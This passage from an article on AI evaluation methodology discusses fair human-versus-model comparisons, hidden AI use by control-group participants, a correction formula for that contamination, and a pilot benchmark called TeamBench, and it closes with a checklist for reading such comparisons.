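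Kang and colleagues then measured how much viewing conditions affect people's scores, using 960 questions from ten existing tests. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who saw the image briefly, and 6 beat those who had unlimited time. A company could truthfully describe the seven models that beat only the first group as either better or worse than people, depending on which comparison it cited.

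They recommend the more generous conditions as the standard, because models also receive the question together with the image. People and models should have the same questions, answer options and scoring. Giving people the original two to five options instead of two lowered their accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Even 81% is not an upper limit on human ability, because participants could not zoom in on small details.

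Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, also want researchers to match the difficulty of the tasks and to report how many people took part, how expert they were and how much their scores varied. They criticise one claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator. They also advise researchers to consider leaving out items that are too hard or frustrating for people, because participants may stop trying, but this can skew the comparison. If researchers drop these items only from the human test, the human score becomes too high relative to the model's. If they drop them from both tests, they may remove the items on which the model has its greatest advantage.

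*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, developers should report participants' qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline.

For TeamBench, the most important conditions are probably programming experience, practice with the website and a reason to do well. A person who spends three minutes approving an agent's work might do much better if their pay depended on the final grade.

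### People who secretly use AI

A solo baseline also requires people to actually work alone. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run experiments on how AI changes human performance. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot.

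Online experiments are especially vulnerable to people in the control group using AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem on a computer and write a reply to their boss, and gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. In a study like this, people who aren't given the assistant may be able to open another chatbot in a separate window.

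Hidden use normally makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose people average 50 points alone and 70 with AI. If 13 of 100 people in the solo group secretly use it and gain as much as everyone else, the solo average rises to 52.6, and the apparent benefit falls from 20 points to 17.4. When hidden users gain as much as the others, analysts can correct for this:

Benefit of using AI = difference between the groups as assigned ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the solo group)

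If everyone in the AI group used AI, the corrected result is 17.4 ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 20 points. Cruces and colleagues found that the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the less educated people without the assistant had secretly used AI, the same correction would raise this to about 1.38.

Removing the hidden users, if researchers can identify them, is another exclusion after assignment. Suppose the 13 hidden users are weaker than average and would have scored 30 alone, while the other 87 score 53. Without the 13, the solo average is 53 and the apparent benefit is 17 points, which is further from the true benefit than before. The AI group still includes its weaker members, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

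Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested preventing or detecting hidden AI use by providing laptops with restricted access, blocking AI websites or monitoring participants. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the session, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment. Some interviewees would then exclude those who broke the rules. It seems better to keep them in the main analysis and use their answers to estimate the correction.

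Researchers sometimes call an estimate conservative when it includes solo participants who secretly used AI, because the true benefit of the assistant is probably larger. That is reassuring for a company deciding whether to buy an AI tool. But in a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. If solo participants secretly use a better, newer model than the one in the experiment, the official assistant may even appear to make people perform worse.

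Hidden AI use could also have affected TeamBench's solo sessions, because participants worked through a website. The pilot's six analysis rules do not mention it.

### What the pilot supports about people and models

The data do not show that Claude Opus 4.7 is far better than people working alone, although the model passed 35.6% of its tasks by itself and people had one confirmed pass in 12 solo sessions, or 8%. Even if we treat the 12 sessions as independent, a 95% interval for the human pass rate runs from about 1.5% to 35%. Six people did those sessions, on ten tasks they chose themselves, while the model attempted a different set of 90. The count of human passes is also a minimum.

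Kim and colleagues say that the pilot does not precisely rank people and models. It also does not show whether people or AI verifiers were the better reviewers, because the two groups judged work on different tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stronger claims, which should include the people and tasks, the access to AI that participants were assigned, the size of the effect with its interval, and the comparison. A claim that TeamBench's hybrids outperform people alone cannot follow this template because nobody assigned participants to the modes.

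Some of the missing comparisons would take little work. Kim and colleagues have released records of their model runs for each task, so anyone could compare partial scores between model runs and human sessions where the task and seed match. This would remove differences in difficulty between the tasks given to people and to models, although there would still be very few people.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

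- Did every mode have the same tasks, or at least tasks of similar difficulty by a rating that does not depend on the results?
- Who decided which people and tasks went into each mode?
- How many sessions started, finished and entered the analysis in each mode?
- Does any exclusion depend on what participants did, or apply to only one mode?
- What is the result with everyone included, and could the missing sessions reverse it?
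- In a paired comparison, on how many tasks did the two modes have different results?
- How many different people, tasks and model runs are behind the total number of sessions?
- How many comparisons did the researchers make, including any they did not report?
- How do they know that people in the solo mode worked without AI?
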